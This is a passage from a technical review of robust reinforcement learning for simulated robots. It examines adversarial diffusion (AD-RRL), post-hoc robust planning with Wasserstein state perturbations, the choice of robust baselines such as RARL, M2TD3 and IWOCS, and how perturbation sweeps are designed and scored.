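The guide shifts only the states, and PolyGRAD's mechanism still produces the actions. Because the policy is stochastic, an adversary without this restriction could lower the return by making the policy's unlucky actions more common, which would have little to do with friction or mass.

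The ten-step length weakens the connection to CVaR in two ways. First, AD-RRL gives the adversary a new budget for every ten-step trajectory. With α = 0.1 and the budget spread evenly, the adversary can raise each transition probability along a trajectory by a factor of 1.26, compared with 1.002 if one budget covered a full 1,000-step Hopper episode. Second, the policy's value estimates come from guided trajectories, so they include the effect of an adversary that continues after the tenth step. The result is closer to a rectangular adversary than to the CVaR of a whole episode.

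The length also limits which bad outcomes the guide can find. Ten steps of Hopper last 0.08 seconds. A Hopper that begins to tip forward may collect its full reward in that time and fall a moment later, and a guide that uses only the rewards in the window would not favor this trajectory. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for guides that steer toward high rewards. In their small example, a three-step window steers the model away from a path that leads to a reward of 10 just after the window ends. They replace the sum of rewards with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state, including its long-term effects. They aim for faster learning, not robustness, but an adversary could use the advantage with the opposite sign. RMBPO's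 adversary already accounts for long-term effects because its loss includes the value of the next state.

### Whether the step size keeps the promised limit

The derivation of c_i checks the weight ξ_i only at the mean of the shifted Gaussian, but the model draws samples from all around that mean. Let u be the number of standard deviations by which a sample lies beyond the shifted mean, measured in the direction of lower return. Substituting into the formula for ξ_i gives

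log ξ_i = log η_i + u √(2 log η_i)

The weight exceeds its allowance whenever u is positive, which is true of half of all samples. For α = 0.1 and ten steps, the allowance is 1.26, and a sample at u = 2 has a weight of 4.9. A smaller step size makes large weights rarer but does not bound them, because the ratio of two Gaussians with different means is unbounded. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere assume that trajectories stay in a bounded region, which would make a bound on the weight possible, but they would have to check the weight at the edge of the region.

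Taking more denoising steps does not help, because the logarithm of a whole denoising path's weight has mean log(1/α) and variance 2 log(1/α) for any number of steps N. For α = 0.1, the median path weight equals the limit of 10, and about one path in six has a weight above 85. The limit is meant to apply to finished trajectories. A finished trajectory's weight is an average over all the paths that could have led to it, so some of the excess may average out, but the proof does not establish that all of it does.

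A weaker guarantee still holds for the KL divergence between guided and ordinary generation. This divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the weight, so the step size fixes it at log(1/α) for denoising paths, and it can be no larger for finished trajectories. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines the *entropic value-at-risk* of returns as the lowest mean over all distributions within a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the nominal one. According to *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026), the worst of these distributions multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential function of the outcome. AD-RRL's steering factor, exp(−c_i Z), is also exponential.

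The entropic measure is at least as pessimistic as CVaR at the same α. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) ranks four measures for costs from least to most conservative as the mean, CVaR, entropic value-at-risk and the worst case. In the example with ten returns and α = 0.2, the entropic value is 12.9 and CVaR is 15. The entropic adversary gives the return of 10 a probability of 0.77, which is 7.7 times its nominal probability and exceeds CVaR's limit of 5 times. For normally distributed returns and α = 0.1, CVaR is 1.75 standard deviations below the mean and the entropic value is 2.15 below.

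AD-RRL can still be useful as a robust method despite the error in the proof, but the error changes what α means. A policy trained with α = 0.1 has not necessarily trained on the worst 10 percent of trajectories, because the adversary may be stronger than that, so α is better treated as a strength setting to choose by experiment.

### Whether reweighting can produce a heavier robot

An adversary that multiplies probabilities cannot make a zero-probability trajectory possible, so AD-RRL has the same support problem as RMBPO's KL set. Ganguly and Křetínský show the effect in a five-state example with a disaster that has probability zero under the nominal model. When they raised the loss from the disaster from 50 to 1,000, the entropic value-at-risk did not change. A measure that instead penalizes the adversary for how far it moves probability between states rose by 807.5. CVaR has the same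 problem as the entropic measure, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten leaves it at zero.

A learned diffusion model can make a changed robot's trajectories too unlikely to fit within the adversary's budget, even though it will not give them a probability of exactly zero. In the RMBPO example, a 10 percent rise in gravity produced a KL divergence of about 1.2 per step under a precise model and 0.012 under a less precise one. Gravity pulls in the same direction at every step, so if the model's errors are independent from step to step, the divergence over ten steps is about 12 under the precise model. With α = 0.1, the budget is log 10, or 2.3. The adversary could make this change only if α were lowered to about 0.000005. Under the less precise model, the ten-step total would be 0.12, well within the budget. A much heavier robot would usually produce a larger divergence than a slightly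 heavier one.

Denoising also keeps the imagined trajectories realistic and close to nominal physics. Guidance can push a trajectory toward states the nominal robot would never reach, but the network learned to remove whatever does not look like its training data, so later steps tend to pull the trajectory back.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere offer a similar explanation for one of their own results. AD-RRL mostly matched or beat PolyGRAD and the other baselines in their perturbation sweeps, but its return still fell under extreme changes, such as a very heavy cart in the pole-balancing task. They suggest that the model generates difficult trajectories that remain plausible under the policy and the nominal dynamics, so it may rarely generate the trajectories that extreme changes lead to. They do not test this hypothesis. One test would be to record short trajectories from the heavier system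 and measure how likely they are under the diffusion model, with and without guidance.

A policy may still do better on a heavier robot without having trained on one. If the guided trajectories make the robot slow and unsteady, the policy may learn to keep a safety margin that also helps when the robot is heavier. This would explain gains under moderate changes, but it gives no reason to expect the policy to handle large ones.

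Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, steer rollouts toward bad outcomes within a divergence bound, as AD-RRL does, but also train on an ensemble of dynamics models, sampling more often from those in which the current policy does badly. If the ensemble includes a heavier robot, its trajectories come from a model with the extra weight, so the adversary does not have to produce them by reweighting nominal ones. The designer must decide in advance which changes to include and needs a way to model them, which data from the nominal environment alone cannot provide.

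## Adding robustness when the agent acts, without retraining

RMBPO and AD-RRL both fix the strength of the adversary before training, so a designer who wants a more cautious agent has to train a new one. In their 2026 paper on post-hoc robustness, Herremans and colleagues apply the adversary only when the agent acts. They start from an ordinary MBPO agent, trained in the nominal environment, and change none of its networks. Before every action, their algorithm simulates many plans in the agent's learned transition model, replacing each predicted state with a somewhat worse one. The agent then takes the first action of a plan that still scores well.

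### Planning with a frozen agent

Control engineers use the name *model predictive control* for this pattern of planning several steps ahead, executing one action and planning again from wherever the robot ends up. The planner here is the one that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) used in *TD-MPC2*, a model-based algorithm that plans during training as well as afterwards. At each time step it works as follows:

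1. The planner draws candidate sequences of N actions from a Gaussian distribution, with the trained policy supplying the starting point. TD-MPC2 draws 512 candidates by default.
2. The transition model predicts the outcome of each sequence, one step at a time, from the robot's current state.
3. After each prediction, the adversary adds a small displacement δ to the predicted state s′ to lower its value. The next prediction starts from the displaced state.
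4. If the networks in MBPO's ensemble disagree too much about a step, the rollout stops there.
5. A sequence's score is its discounted predicted reward plus the value of the state it ends in. The planner shifts the Gaussian toward the high-scoring sequences and goes back to the first step. After seven rounds, the agent executes the first action.

The adversary finds δ by gradient descent on the agent's value function V:

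δ ← Proj( δ − α ∇V(s′ + δ) / ‖∇V(s′ + δ)‖ )

Each update moves the state a distance α in the direction that lowers value fastest. If δ is then longer than the allowed radius, "Proj" shrinks it back to that length. One to three updates were always enough.

The fourth step is needed because a planner that searches for high scores will also find places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. The algorithm measures disagreement as the largest distance between any two networks' predictions for the same state and action, and it stops the rollout when this exceeds a threshold h. The idea comes from offline learning, where *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sent the agent from any unreliable state and action to a permanent halt state with a large negative reward. *Back on Track* (2026) instead has the planner sample only near the fixed policy's own action, since implausible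 actions lead to errors that a planner can exploit.

Herremans and colleagues do not specify what value a cut rollout receives, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose one. Ending the sum early with nothing added would lower a plan's score in Hopper, where rewards are almost always positive, and raise it in Reacher, the other task they used, where every reward is zero or negative. Adding V at the last reliable state would avoid both distortions.

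### Measuring distance between states

Because a KL set cannot represent any change to a deterministic simulator, the post-hoc method uses *optimal transport cost*, which measures how far probability has to move. If the nominal distribution of next states is a pile of sand, the cost of changing it into another distribution is the least work (amount of sand times distance) that reshapes one pile into the other. In symbols,

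OTC(P₀, P) = min over ν of E( d(x, y) ), with (x, y) drawn from ν

where ν is a joint distribution that pairs next states x from P₀ with next states y from P, and d is the cost of moving from x to y. The uncertainty set contains, for each state and action, every P whose cost is at most a chosen ε. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, introduced this general form. It includes the better-known Wasserstein distance, which is what Herremans and colleagues get by taking d to be ordinary Euclidean distance.

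In a deterministic simulator, each next-state distribution is a single point, so the Wasserstein distance between two of them is the distance between the two next states. For a Hopper under 10 percent stronger gravity, that distance is about 0.0078, the extra downward speed in meters per second after one step. According to *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wasserstein sets can in general include distributions that put probability on next states outside the nominal model's support.

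The radius is also in the units of the state, so it can be checked against physics. Herremans and colleagues list r = 0.06 for Hopper. If the planner works in the simulator's own units, the adversary could use the whole radius to add 0.06 meters per second of downward speed at every step, which has the same effect as a 76 percent rise in gravity. However, their formulas write the radius as r². Read literally, that is 0.0036, enough for a rise of only 5 percent. Anyone reproducing the results should check which radius the code uses.

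A single radius also treats all the numbers in the state alike, although some are angles and others are speeds. With a radius of 0.06, the adversary could tilt the torso by 0.06 radians in 0.008 seconds, and four such pushes would take an upright Hopper past the 0.2 radians at which the episode ends. No plausible change in mass or friction would tilt the torso that fast. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the choice of metric determines which perturbations count as plausible. Queeney and colleagues chose a cost that measures each displacement as a percentage of how much the state variable would have changed anyway, so the adversary can tilt a barely rotating torso only slightly more.

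Queeney and colleagues also proved that an adversary can find the worst distribution in the set by displacing individual next states, which is far easier than searching over distributions. They limit the average displacement, whereas Herremans and colleagues limit every displacement. Under an average limit of 0.06, an adversary could move the robot by 0.12 half of the time and not at all otherwise. *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two limits lead to the same worst value if the value function and the cost are convex, but value functions generally are not convex. The average limit has no advantage for a perturbation sweep, because a Hopper with a heavier torso still has exactly one next state for each state and action.

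Transport sets have also worked in training. Queeney and colleagues used them to train agents on five simulated control tasks with safety constraints. The agents met the constraint in 87 percent of test cases, compared with 51 percent for the non-robust version. Their average reward was 6 percent higher across the test environments, but in most cases it was lower in the nominal environment.

### The adversary minimizes the wrong value

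The planner computes the value of a plan backward from its last state:

V_k(s_k) = r(s_k, a_k) + γV_{k+1}(s_{k+1}), with V_N = V

Here s_{k+1} is the state with the lowest V within the allowed radius of the model's prediction. For N = 1, this is exactly one robust Bellman backup applied to V. For longer plans, this equivalence no longer holds, because MBPO learned V under nominal physics, so V doesn't account for pushes after the current one. A true worst-case adversary would minimize the *robust* value function, which accounts for the adversary's later pushes. Kuang and colleagues learn such a function during training, but an agent trained by MBPO doesn't have one.

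In an invented example, the adversary can push a landing Hopper into state A, with a nominal value of 200, or state B, with a nominal value of 210. Under further pushes, the Hopper still collects 190 from A, but from B one more push makes it fall and it collects 50. The post-hoc adversary picks A because its nominal value is lower, so the planner scores the landing at about 190 when the worst case is 50.

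Apart from model error, the score is never below the true worst case for the same radius, because the adversary's pushes are all moves that a perfect adversary could have made, and V does not account for any pushes after the end of the plan. Longer plans make the score more pessimistic, but Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to approach the robust value.

They argue that the mismatch matters little in many control problems, because a push that is bad under one value function is usually bad under the other. For example, a fallen Hopper has a value of 0 under both. The argument is reasonable for Hopper, where falling accounts for much of the lost return. Reacher never ends an episode early, so there the argument depends only on the two functions being generally similar.

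### Results on Reacher and Hopper

Reacher is a two-jointed robot arm that has to bring its fingertip to a random target within 50 steps. Herremans and colleagues trained MBPO for 15,000 steps on Reacher and 125,000 on Hopper, with five random seeds each. They then changed Hopper's torso mass and friction, and the arm's joint damping and gear ratio, which sets how much torque a command produces. They changed each parameter alone and also two at once, and averaged the return over 20 episodes for each seed and setting.

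In every case, changed physics reduced the robust planner's return less than the original MBPO policy's. The results appear only as curves, so the gain is hard to quantify. The bands around the curves are nominal 95 percent bootstrap intervals over five seeds, but their true coverage is at most about 94 percent.

The right non-robust baseline for the robust agent is the same planner without the adversary's pushes, which Herremans and colleagues also tested. MBPO is a worse baseline because it lacks both the planner and the adversary. On Hopper, the pushes were often the only source of improvement. On Reacher, planning alone already made the agent considerably more robust, so a comparison with MBPO would attribute part of the planner's benefit to the adversary.

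*Inherently Robust Control through Maximum-Entropy Learning-Based Rollout* (Bok, Mirchev and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence that planning at deployment helps without an adversary. Its planner also starts from a trained policy and a learned model, but adds a bonus for keeping the distribution of actions broad. In simulated walking and running tasks with altered limbs or disabled joints, planning generally improved on the starting policy. On a real robot arm, it ended 11.7 percent closer to the target on average over 20 test runs.

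Cutting unreliable rollouts was essential. On Reacher, the robust planner without the cut did worse than the MBPO policy it was meant to improve. The adversary also makes rollouts less reliable, because it pushes them away from the states the model was trained on.

Plan length mattered on Hopper but not on Reacher, where five steps were always enough. On Hopper, longer plans made the agent more robust up to about 70 steps, beyond which the model's errors outweighed the benefit. Herremans and colleagues chose 40 steps, or 0.32 seconds of hopping. According to *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), planning H steps ahead also reduces the dependence on errors in the value function by a factor of at least γ^(H−1). For 40 steps and γ = 0.99 this is 0.68, a modest gain.

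They also varied the radius on Hopper. Values of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked well, but return dropped at 0.12. The plots of plan length and radius have no confidence intervals, so they are better evidence of where the method breaks down than of which working setting is best.

### Whether the planner can run in real time

Planning time matters more on a real robot than in a simulator, which can pause while the planner computes. The table gives the planning time per action on four graphics processors, including the time to copy data to and from the processor.

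| Processor | Hopper, 20-step plans | Reacher, 5-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 0.09 s | 0.015 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.12 s | 0.024 s |
| A6000 | 0.15 s | 0.019 s |
| H200 | 0.09 s | 0.014 s |
| Time between actions in the simulator | 0.008 s | 0.02 s |

According to the Farama Foundation's *Reacher* page, the arm acts every 0.02 seconds, so the planner could keep up on three of the four processors. On an RTX 4090, it would have 5 milliseconds left for reading the sensors and sending the command. On Hopper, the planner is 11 times too slow on the same hardware. Those timings are for 20-step plans, but the listed setting is 40. If planning time grows in proportion to plan length, the planner would be about 22 times too slow on Hopper.

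Many robots do not need a new plan every 8 milliseconds. Bok and colleagues' planner sent joint velocities to the arm ten times a second, and a simple controller converted them into torques a thousand times a second. A planner that takes 0.09 seconds would just fit within that schedule, but the agent would need a model trained at the slower rate.

The planning time also makes testing slow. Planning a full Hopper episode takes 90 seconds with 20-step plans on an RTX 4090, so a sweep over ten torso masses, with five seeds and 20 episodes each, could take 25 hours if the episodes run one after another. The MBPO policy alone needs only one pass through a small network per action.

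### Choosing the strength after training

The main practical gain is that one trained agent can be run at many robustness strengths. Comparing five strengths with five seeds each takes 25 training runs with RMBPO and five with the post-hoc method. If the deployed robot matches the simulator, the operator can switch the planner off and recover the original agent exactly. Bok and colleagues report the same advantage for their action-diversity bonus, which they can adjust during planning, whereas changing it in the trained policy requires a full new training run.

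Even without retraining, adding robustness can lower the return in the nominal environment, because a planner that expects bad outcomes can choose overly cautious actions there too. When Herremans and colleagues tuned the method, they raised the radius from 0.01 until the nominal return collapsed, lowered the threshold h to restore it, and repeated this until they gained no more robustness. A new radius may therefore need a new threshold. The method is also limited by what the agent has learned. Its candidate plans start from a policy that learned to hop under nominal physics, and looking ahead a third of a second may make a landing safer but is unlikely to discover a different gait.

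The tuning procedure leaves some doubt about the size of the reported gains. To know when robustness stopped improving, Herremans and colleagues had to test the agent under changed physics, and they do not say which changes they used. If they used the same mass and friction values as in the final sweeps, the results show how well the method does when it is tuned on the test conditions. As with RMBPO, they took the Hopper parameters from the 2017 paper on adversarial training, but r and h could still have been tuned to those parameters. The doubt is greater for Bok and colleagues' results, because they searched for the best planner settings separately for each perturbation.

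On Hopper, the method works equally well with radii from 0.045 to 0.075, which is somewhat reassuring because its success does not depend on a lucky choice within that range. But Reacher needed a radius of 0.3, five times Hopper's, so a good value for one robot gives little guidance for another. Someone with a new robot would have to tune the radius again, on perturbations other than those used to report the result.

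## Choosing the baselines

On Reacher, the post-hoc planner's adversary looked much more useful when the agent was compared with plain MBPO than when the same agent was compared with the planner without an adversary. A fair test of a robust agent therefore needs several baselines, because each comparison measures something different.

### Four baselines and their questions

Comparing the robust agent with its non-robust counterpart shows whether the robustness component makes a difference. The two must share everything else: the networks, the number of updates, the real steps and, for RMBPO, the noise on the actions. The cleanest way to get the counterpart is to run the same code with the robustness strength set to zero. RMBPO with η = 0 still has its second network, which then only imitates the transition model, so this run also controls for any effect of learning from an imperfect copy.

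Comparison with a well-tuned model-free agent shows whether the learned model was useful. The usual candidates are PPO, TRPO, SAC (the soft actor-critic inside MBPO) and TD3. PPO and TRPO learn from data the current policy has just collected and limit how much each update can change the policy, while SAC and TD3 reuse old data. If plain SAC keeps more of its return on a slippery floor than RMBPO does, RMBPO's adversary may only be compensating for a weakness that the learned model introduced.

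Domain randomization only varies the simulator and otherwise trains as usual, so comparing against it shows whether the adversary was necessary. A worst-case method that can change the simulator's physics gives a rough idea of how much protection an agent can gain by training on actual changes in mass and friction.

In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere covered all four roles by comparing AD-RRL with PolyGRAD, with PPO and TRPO, with domain randomization, and with the worst-case method M2TD3. Only PolyGRAD shares the rest of AD-RRL's algorithm, so only that comparison isolates the effect of steering toward bad trajectories.

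### How the robust baselines train

**Domain randomization** draws new physical parameters from a chosen range at the start of each episode, usually uniformly. The policy is not told the parameters, so it has to learn to move in a way that works well on average. An example from Bok and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the range. A ball has to cross a maze, and at test time three blocks stand between it and the goal. One policy, trained with blocks that appeared at random in a limited region, learned to avoid the whole region. It had the highest return in the blocked maze, but it always took the same path and would probably fail if that path were blocked. Another policy, trained with blocks that could obstruct any route, learned to ignore them and take roughly the shortest route, which made it much less robust.

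**RARL** (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second agent to push the robot. The second agent's return is the negative of the robot's, and the two take turns learning. In RRLS, the MuJoCo benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues, the adversary in the Hopper task pushes the foot with up to 3 newtons in each of two directions, less than a tenth of the torso's weight. Mass and friction keep their nominal values, so a RARL agent never trains with a heavier torso. In RRLS, RARL's worst-case return was better than TD3's, but its average return was usually worse.

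**NR-MDP** (noisy-action robust MDP) lets the adversary change the agent's commands. If w is the adversary's share, the simulator executes

(1 − w) · (agent's action) + w · (adversary's action)

With w = 0.1, an adversary's action of −1 reduces a full command of 1 to 0.8. Like the action noise in the RMBPO experiments, this disturbance resembles a weak or unreliable motor more than a change in mass. In RRLS, the method did worse than plain TD3 in the worst case.

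**M2TD3** lets the adversary pick the physical parameters themselves. Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method...*, start from TD3, which learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return after action a in state s. They add the physical parameters ω, such as friction and torso mass, as a third input. Training then works as follows:

1. Each episode runs in the simulator with a newly drawn ω, and the algorithm stores ω with every transition.
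2. Q(s, a, ω) learns from the stored transitions, so it can estimate the policy's return under any parameters in the range.
3. The policy changes in the direction that raises Q, while a guess at the worst parameters changes in the direction that lowers it.

If training uses a single guess at the worst-case physics parameters, the policy may become robust around one bad friction value and still fail at another. M2TD3 therefore keeps several guesses and trains the policy against whichever is currently the worst. It redraws a guess that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. The parameters stay fixed during an episode, as in a perturbation sweep. Tanabe and colleagues give the example of mass-produced robot arms, which differ slightly from one another but do not change while they work.

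**CVaR-PPO** adds a constraint on the CVaR of returns to PPO, so the policy cannot raise its mean return by letting its worst episodes get much worse. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) introduced it under the name CPPO. The method needs only the nominal environment. Chow and colleagues proved a link between CVaR and changed dynamics, but it is of little use in a deterministic simulator, where episodes differ only in the robot's starting position and the policy's random actions. The worst 10 percent of episodes therefore include unlucky starts and actions, but none with a heavier robot.

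**IWOCS** (incremental worst-case search) replaces the contest between agent and adversary with a series of ordinary training runs. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the parameter range for the setting in which the current agent does worst.
3. Train an ordinary SAC agent in that setting and add it to a collection.
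4. Form a new agent from the collection. In each state, it compares the SAC agents' value estimates and acts with the policy whose estimate is lowest.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the search returns a setting that is already in the collection.

Each SAC agent has a small network trained to predict the next state in that agent's setting. This baseline uses the agent's estimate only if the network predicted the last step accurately. If no estimate passes this check, the default policy acts. The check probably also works as a rough test of which physics the robot is currently in, a test the other baselines lack.

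The reported "2.04-fold improvement" of IWOCS over M2TD3 in worst-case performance is an average over eleven combinations of robot and parameter range, on a scale that puts TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1. IWOCS therefore gained about twice as much over TD3 as M2TD3 did, which does not mean its return was twice as high. Much of the improvement comes from the two Hopper combinations, where IWOCS scored 6.52 and 4.94. The other nine average 1.22, and IWOCS scored only 0.27 and 0.28 on the four-legged Ant. These figures come from a version that finds the worst parameters by grid search. With an evolutionary search, which scales better to many parameters, the overall average was 1.88.

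The compared methods also use different base algorithms. IWOCS uses SAC, while the scores for the other methods come from the paper by Tanabe and colleagues, where M2TD3 and domain randomization build on TD3. This comparison leaves out plain SAC and IWOCS's own default policy, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the gain comes from the search for bad parameters.

### What each method may see during training

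Zouitine and colleagues divide robust methods into those that can sample only the nominal environment and those that can sample the whole uncertainty set. Whether the training range is the same as the test range also matters when judging a sweep.

| Method | What varies during training | Access |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, TRPO, SAC, TD3, MBPO, PolyGRAD | Nothing | Nominal environment only |
| CVaR-PPO | Nothing, but bad episodes count for more | Nominal environment only |
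| RMBPO, AD-RRL | The learned model's predictions | Nominal environment only |
| Post-hoc planner | Nothing (the adversary acts only at deployment) | Nominal environment for training, changed physics for tuning |
| NR-MDP | Part of each command | Nominal environment with altered commands |
| RARL | Forces on the robot | Adjustable simulator, with nominal mass and friction |
| Domain randomization | Randomly drawn parameters | Adjustable simulator (in RRLS, the test range itself) |
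| M2TD3 | Parameters the adversary picks | Adjustable simulator (in RRLS, the test range itself) |
| IWOCS | The worst parameters found so far | Adjustable simulator (in its published tests, the test range itself) |

Many methods called robust never train under changed physics. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust algorithms with a shared benchmark, lists fifteen robust methods and marks only RARL, domain randomization and one method for safety constraints as collecting experience in a deliberately altered simulator.

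Comparing across these classes can make a method look worse than it is. In RRLS, domain randomization trains on the same range of floors and masses used in the test. Even if RMBPO loses to it, RMBPO may still be the best choice for someone with one real robot and no adjustable simulator, who cannot use domain randomization. Zouitine and colleagues left methods that train only in the nominal environment out of RRLS, arguing that these perform worse because they cannot learn from other dynamics.

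A comparison can also make a method look better than it is. An agent that beats domain randomization may have beaten a version with a badly chosen randomization range or too few training steps. Bok and colleagues trained their domain-randomized agents on the test perturbations, which favors the baseline, but they also tuned their own planner separately for each perturbation. Domain randomization did better when limb lengths or joint damping changed, and the planner did better when a joint stopped working. Both methods used information about the test conditions, so these results are weak evidence of how either would handle changes its designers did not expect.

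In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and the model-based TD-MPC2 on 18 control tasks with several widths of randomization. Agents trained on wider ranges that included the test conditions did not consistently outperform agents trained on narrower ranges that missed them.

A practical solution is to run domain randomization twice, once over the test range and once over a range chosen before seeing the test. The first run is a reference for what an informed agent can do, and a method that learns only from the nominal environment has done well if it comes close. If the method loses to the second run, it is of little use to anyone with an adjustable simulator.

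### Why "non-robust" is a matter of degree

SAC adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages the agent to vary its actions unless one is clearly better. MBPO trains its policy with SAC, so it has this bonus too. The bonus is a *regularizer*, an extra term in the training objective that discourages extreme solutions. Adding some regularizers is equivalent to training against an adversary.

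A small example shows why. Suppose an agent has two actions with rewards r₁ = 10 and r₂ = 9.8, and takes them with probabilities π₁ and π₂. An adversary who knows these probabilities can change the rewards by e₁ and e₂, as long as e₁² + e₂² is at most ρ². The agent's worst-case reward is

min over e of ( π₁(r₁ + e₁) + π₂(r₂ + e₂) ) = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ − ρ√(π₁² + π₂²)

The right-hand side is the ordinary reward minus a penalty, with no adversary. With ρ = 1, an agent that always takes the better action loses the full penalty of 1 and gets 9, while an agent that tosses a coin loses 0.71 and gets 9.19. A designer who adds this penalty to encourage exploration therefore also trains the agent against an adversary, perhaps without knowing it. Zouitine and colleagues report that Derman, Geist and Mannor showed in 2021 that a policy trained with a regularizer in one MDP is robust to a set of MDPs around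 it.

The example concerns rewards, whereas a perturbation sweep changes the dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that training with an entropy bonus maximizes a lower bound on a worst-case objective for changes in rewards or dynamics, so it gives some protection against certain changes in dynamics. They add that this does not make it the best robust method available. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any collection of reward functions, there is a single reward function for which training with an entropy bonus gives the policy with the best worst-case return over the collection. This result sounds stronger but is less useful, because the proof builds that reward function from the robust policy itself, so a designer would have to solve the robust problem first.

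In the maze experiments by Bok and colleagues, policies with little or no entropy bonus always got stuck at the blocks. A policy with a well-chosen bonus got through more often, but its return in the open maze fell considerably. They chose the bonus by testing in the blocked maze, so this is close to the best that the bonus could do. In simulated walking and running tasks, policies with the bonus generally coped better with changes to the robot, but when one hip joint of the running robot was disabled, the policy with the bonus got stuck at the start of every episode.

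A method can show a larger gain over TD3, which has no entropy bonus, than it would over SAC. The robust agent and its non-robust counterpart should therefore use the same entropy setting. A counterpart with a larger bonus is also worth testing. Like an adversary, the larger bonus adds one setting to tune, and if it gives the same protection, the adversary was unnecessary.

### A world-model agent in a different car

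DreamerV3 is a well-known model-based agent that learns a *world model*, which compresses images into a compact internal state and predicts how that state changes. It trains its policy inside that model. In *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 in a driving simulator with a car that weighed 1,100 kilograms and could turn its wheels by up to 40 degrees. They then tested it with each of these values multiplied by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5, running 100 episodes for each of the 25 combinations. Despite DreamerV3's entropy bonus, its return held up in some combinations near the original values but fell substantially in most of the others.

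One combination scaled both the car's mass and its maximum wheel angle by 0.75, to 825 kilograms and 30 degrees. The same steering command turned the wheels less, and the same throttle made the car accelerate faster. DreamerV3 left the road, although it had reached its destination in the original car with the same random seed for traffic. The world model's prediction errors also rose on parts of the route, so an agent of this kind could at least detect that something had changed.

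Li and colleagues' own agent models the car separately from its surroundings and uses a controller to follow the policy's targets. It was stable when the mass changed, but it too did worse with a smaller steering angle. A further version, trained on imagined trajectories of cars with different parameters, improved the return at the smallest steering angle. This version receives the ratio of the new parameters to the old ones as an input and DreamerV3 does not, so its lead over DreamerV3 comes from both a better training method and the extra information.

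The study also included SAC and PPO, but neither learned to drive well within the allotted steps. At the intersection, SAC reached its destination in none of the test episodes and PPO in 8 percent, compared with 91 percent for DreamerV3. Li and colleagues sensibly left both out of the test with changed cars. The return of an agent that never learned the task can hardly fall, so the agent could look perfectly robust on a plot of return relative to the nominal value.

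### What spoils a comparison

Untuned baselines are harder to spot than agents that learned nothing. Tanabe and colleagues cite reports of robust methods that sometimes did worse than their own non-robust baselines in the worst case, so even a sound idea can lose to its baseline if its settings are poor. An experimenter who tries five values of η for RMBPO should also try five ranges for domain randomization and five entropy settings for SAC.

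Hamed and colleagues trained six seeds per algorithm and tested only the best run under changed physics. This makes sense for someone who will deploy a single policy, but it favors algorithms whose returns vary more across seeds. If returns are normally distributed, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

Unequal step budgets affect almost any comparison between model-based and model-free agents. RMBPO trained on Hopper for 125,000 real steps, while the agents in RRLS trained for 5 million, 40 times as many. Stopping TD3 at 125,000 steps would test an unfinished agent, but training it longer would hide how much more data it used. It is best to report both results, with the number of steps next to each. Ranking agents by wall-clock time can change the order again. Hamed and colleagues found that PPO needed more steps than SAC and TD-MPC2 but often reached a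 good return sooner, because it ran 2,048 simulators in parallel. The other two used one simulator each, so this ranking reflects common practice more than the limits of the algorithms.

When robust methods build on different base algorithms, it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from the method or the base algorithm. The methods in RobustRLlib build on several, including PPO, TRPO and SAC, and Chen and colleagues conclude that both affect the gains. They therefore report each method's gain over its own base algorithm as well as its gain over the average standard algorithm. Zouitine and colleagues avoid the problem in RRLS by building every method on TD3 with the same network architecture.

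RMBPO and M2TD3 cannot share a non-robust baseline, because RMBPO needs a learned model and M2TD3 does not. An experimenter would have to train four agents, RMBPO, MBPO, M2TD3 and TD3, and compare RMBPO's gain over MBPO with M2TD3's gain over TD3. The results should include all four returns as well as the two gains, since a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement.

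## Choosing the perturbations and scoring the sweep

A perturbation sweep has five steps. The experimenter chooses which physical parameters to change, sets a range for each, builds a grid of test settings, runs every trained policy in every cell with learning switched off, and summarizes the returns. A decision at any step can change which agent ranks highest. The MuJoCo benchmark RRLS is a useful example because Zouitine and colleagues fixed every step in advance and published the raw returns alongside the scores.

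RRLS has six robots. Five of them have three test sets each, which change one, two and three parameters respectively. The pole-balancing robot has only the one- and two-parameter sets. Hopper's three-parameter set is as follows.

| Parameter | Nominal value | Test range |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 1.00 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Torso mass (kg) | 3.53 | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Thigh mass (kg) | 3.93 | 0.1 to 4.0 |

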